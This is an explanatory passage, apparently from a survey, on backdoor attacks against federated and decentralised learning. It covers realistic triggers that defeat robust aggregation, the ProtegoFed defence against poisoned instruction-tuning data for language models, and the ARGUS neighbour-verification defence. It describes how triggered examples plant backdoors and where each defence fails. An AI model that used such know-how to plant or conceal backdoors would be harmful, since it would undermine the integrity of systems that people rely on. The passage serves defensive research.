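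Defences don't always perform better in more realistic tests. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) backdoored a hair-colour classifier using realistic sunglasses as the trigger, which a person could wear. With roughly 10% to 20% of clients malicious, they report high attack success rates under Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and FLAME. They argue that tests with artificial patches can make defences look stronger than they are.

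### Language models and poisoned data at honest clients

Organisations can use federated learning to fine-tune a language model on examples of instructions and good answers. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a backdoor can enter such a system even if every organisation is honest. The organisations collect examples from users' conversations or outside suppliers, and a malicious user can plant triggered examples among them.

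Comparing updates is unlikely to help if every client has a similar share of poisoned data, because the backdoor is then part of what their updates have in common. Norm clipping won't remove it either, because the updates have ordinary lengths. Rejecting every client with poisoned examples would leave the server with no updates.

In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues divided a set of questions and answers among ten clients and poisoned 10% of each client's examples. The backdoor succeeded 91% to 99.8% of the time across two language models and two kinds of trigger. The backdoor began to appear when about 2% of the examples were poisoned. A detector designed for data held in one place found 47% to 79% of the poisoned examples when each client ran it alone, partly because each client had too few examples for the detector to reliably separate poisoned examples from clean ones.

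ProtegoFed therefore has the clients work together to clean their data before training:

1. Each client calculates how each example would change the model and converts that change into frequency components, much as audio software splits a sound into low and high notes.
2. It groups similar examples and sends the server only the centre of its largest group.
3. The server groups these centres. This helps to identify clients whose largest group consists of poisoned examples, which they could easily mistake for normal data.
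4. The clients use the result to find and remove poisoned examples.

The method relies on a backdoor being simpler to learn than the normal task. A backdoor links many different inputs to one fixed answer, whereas normal examples have many different answers. The model therefore learns the backdoor faster, and the backdoor shows up more strongly in the low frequencies.

Zhao and colleagues report that ProtegoFed detected 92% to 100% of poisoned examples on four datasets and reduced attack success to almost zero. The method assumes the clients and server follow the procedure honestly and most of the data overall is clean. The researchers suggest combining it with a filter such as FreqFed to catch malicious clients. A backdoor that produces varied answers might be harder to detect because it would lack the simple pattern ProtegoFed relies on.

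### Training without a central server

Decentralised learning has no server. Each participant, called a node, exchanges models with a few neighbours and averages them with its own. This removes the need to trust a central operator, but no one sees all the updates, so each node has only a few models to compare.

In *Your Neighbors Know*, Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026) tested a network of 16 nodes with a single attacker on non-IID CIFAR-10 data. The backdoor's success rate exceeded 60% on average across the honest nodes and 80% among the attacker's direct neighbours.

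In the ARGUS defence, each node first tries to reconstruct a trigger from every model it receives, using a few of its own images. This causes many false alarms when data are unevenly distributed across nodes. If a neighbour has mostly pictures of cats, for example, its model may predict "cat" so readily that almost any small pattern seems to be a trigger.

A node that finds a possible trigger requests any triggers found by the sender's other neighbours. A real trigger should look similar at every neighbour, perhaps a square in the same corner, whereas false triggers depend on each node's own images and look like scattered patterns that differ between nodes. The node rejects the sender's model if at least $\kappa$ other neighbours report a similar pattern, and eventually stops accepting models from a neighbour that repeatedly fails this test.

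Malicious neighbours can deny finding a trigger to protect an accomplice, or report a false one to discredit an honest node. To prevent this, $\kappa$ must be larger than the expected number of malicious neighbours, and each node needs at least $\kappa + 1$ honest ones. If a node might have two malicious neighbours, $\kappa$ should be at least 3 and the node needs at least four honest neighbours, which could be hard to guarantee in a sparse network.

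Biswas and colleagues report that ARGUS reduced attack success from over 70% to below 7% on CIFAR-10, FEMNIST and TinyImageNet. Clean accuracy stayed within five percentage points of that of an ideal defence that knew who the attackers were. Like FLIP, ARGUS is designed mainly for small patches in a fixed place, so it might miss a natural trigger. It also requires nodes to inspect each other's models, which conflicts with secure aggregation, as server-side defences do.
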